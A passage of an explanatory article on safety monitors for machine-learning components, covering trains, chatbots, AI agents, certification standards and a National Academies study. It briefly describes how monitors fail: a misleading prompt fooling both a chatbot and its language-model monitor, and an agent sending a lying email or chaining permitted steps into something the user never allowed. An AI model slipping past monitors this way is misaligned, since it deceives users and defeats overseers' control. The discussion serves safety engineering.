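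The saving depends on testing the monitor with the same kinds of dangerous commands that the network gives in service. If the network fails mostly in fog, and fog also blinds the monitor's LiDAR, the monitor will miss a much larger fraction of dangerous commands than it did in tests in clear air. A proof of the monitor's logic doesn't prevent this. The quality of the network also still matters, because if it gave a dangerous command every ten hours, the monitor could miss only one in 100 million.

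### Trains and chatbots

A train suits this method well because its state is mostly a position and a speed along a line, and its brakes are well understood. Railways already have detectors that don't use machine learning, and stopping is nearly always allowed. A learned controller could drive the train to save energy or keep to the timetable, while a monitor based on the braking formula enforces the stopping distance.

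A chatbot has a good fallback, since it can refuse to answer. But a verified monitor would need a formal definition of a harmful answer, and nobody has one. A second language model could act as the monitor, but it would be another learned component with its own errors, and the same misleading prompt might fool both.

A verified monitor gives only partial protection when an AI agent operates a computer. The monitor blocks exactly defined actions, such as deleting files outside one folder or making payments above a daily limit. It can't detect whether a permitted email contains a lie, or whether a hundred permitted steps together do something the user would never have allowed.

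### What certifiers accept

Safety standards were developed for components with written requirements. The National Academies distinguish *horizontal* standards, which apply across industries, from *vertical* standards, which apply to a single field. The main horizontal standard for programmable safety systems is IEC 61508. Vertical standards include EN 50716 for railway software, which replaced EN 50128 in 2023, and DO-178C for aviation software.

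IEC 61508 and the railway standard include formal proof among their verification techniques. In aviation, the DO-333 supplement lets an applicant use formal analysis in place of some reviews and tests. The applicant must justify the method and its assumptions, and must still run the software on the real computer.

Bensalem and colleagues write that a learned component must still meet the same functional-safety standards as any other, but that the guidelines offer only high-level principles and leave the methods to the developer. They also show that their error rate for a network is the same quantity as IEC 61508's probability of failure on demand, so in theory a developer could support a modest target with tests alone.

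Standards bodies have started to address AI in safety functions. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in early 2024, describes the properties and difficulties that matter when AI is part of a safety function. As a technical report, it doesn't set requirements. A planned successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to set them, along with validation methods, so that standards such as IEC 61508 can build on both. It was still a draft at the end of 2024, when the National Academies' study closed. EASA's guidance on machine learning adds objectives for the training data, the learning process and the trained model to those for ordinary software.

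A monitor lets developers avoid part of this problem. If the monitor and fallback perform the whole safety function, developers can seek approval for them by the established route, without relying on the network for safety. They then have to show that the network can't interfere with the monitor or fallback. Nesti and colleagues ran the network and the safety functions on one chip but separated them with a *hypervisor*, a program that gives each its own memory and processors. Safety then also depends on the hypervisor working correctly.

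### The National Academies study

The National Academies committee that studied machine learning in safety-critical systems notes that such systems are commonly required to have an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The best image classifier it cites was wrong on 3% of a standard set of photographs. The comparison is rough, since the classifier dates from 2019 and its errors are counted per picture, while aviation counts failures per hour. But better accuracy won't close a gap of seven orders of magnitude, and the committee concludes that existing machine-learning methods can't close it alone. Engineers have to design systems that stay safe when the learned component fails, for example by adding radar and LiDAR.

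The committee's findings bear on all three views in this dispute:

- **Proof.** Methods for verifying networks are orders of magnitude behind current perception models, and scaling them up to give meaningful guarantees for large language models isn't feasible. The committee would like more work on changes such as weather, which matter more in practice than tiny changes to pixels.
- **Testing.** Verification of large networks has to rely on tests, but some of the assumptions behind them can't be checked before deployment. Nobody knows, for instance, whether the unfamiliar objects in a test set resemble those a car will meet later.
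- **Monitoring.** Extra safeguards are routine in safety engineering, but they may not fully make up for a learned component that gets worse in service or doesn't recognise what it sees.

The committee also wants learned components to report how uncertain they are, so that the rest of the system can respond. When a component reports 99% confidence, it should be right 99% of the time. A monitor could act on these reports, but only if the network is well calibrated in the conditions where it is used. A distribution shift can make the calibration worse without any sign in the reported numbers.

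On regulation, the committee finds that current guidance can't meet the demands of safety-critical systems by itself. It recommends that manufacturers show that a system is safe enough before it goes into wide use. An independent body should then analyse crashes and near misses and require changes to systems already in service. In the United States, the FAA usually gets involved early in the development of an aircraft system, while the road safety regulator more often gets involved near the end.
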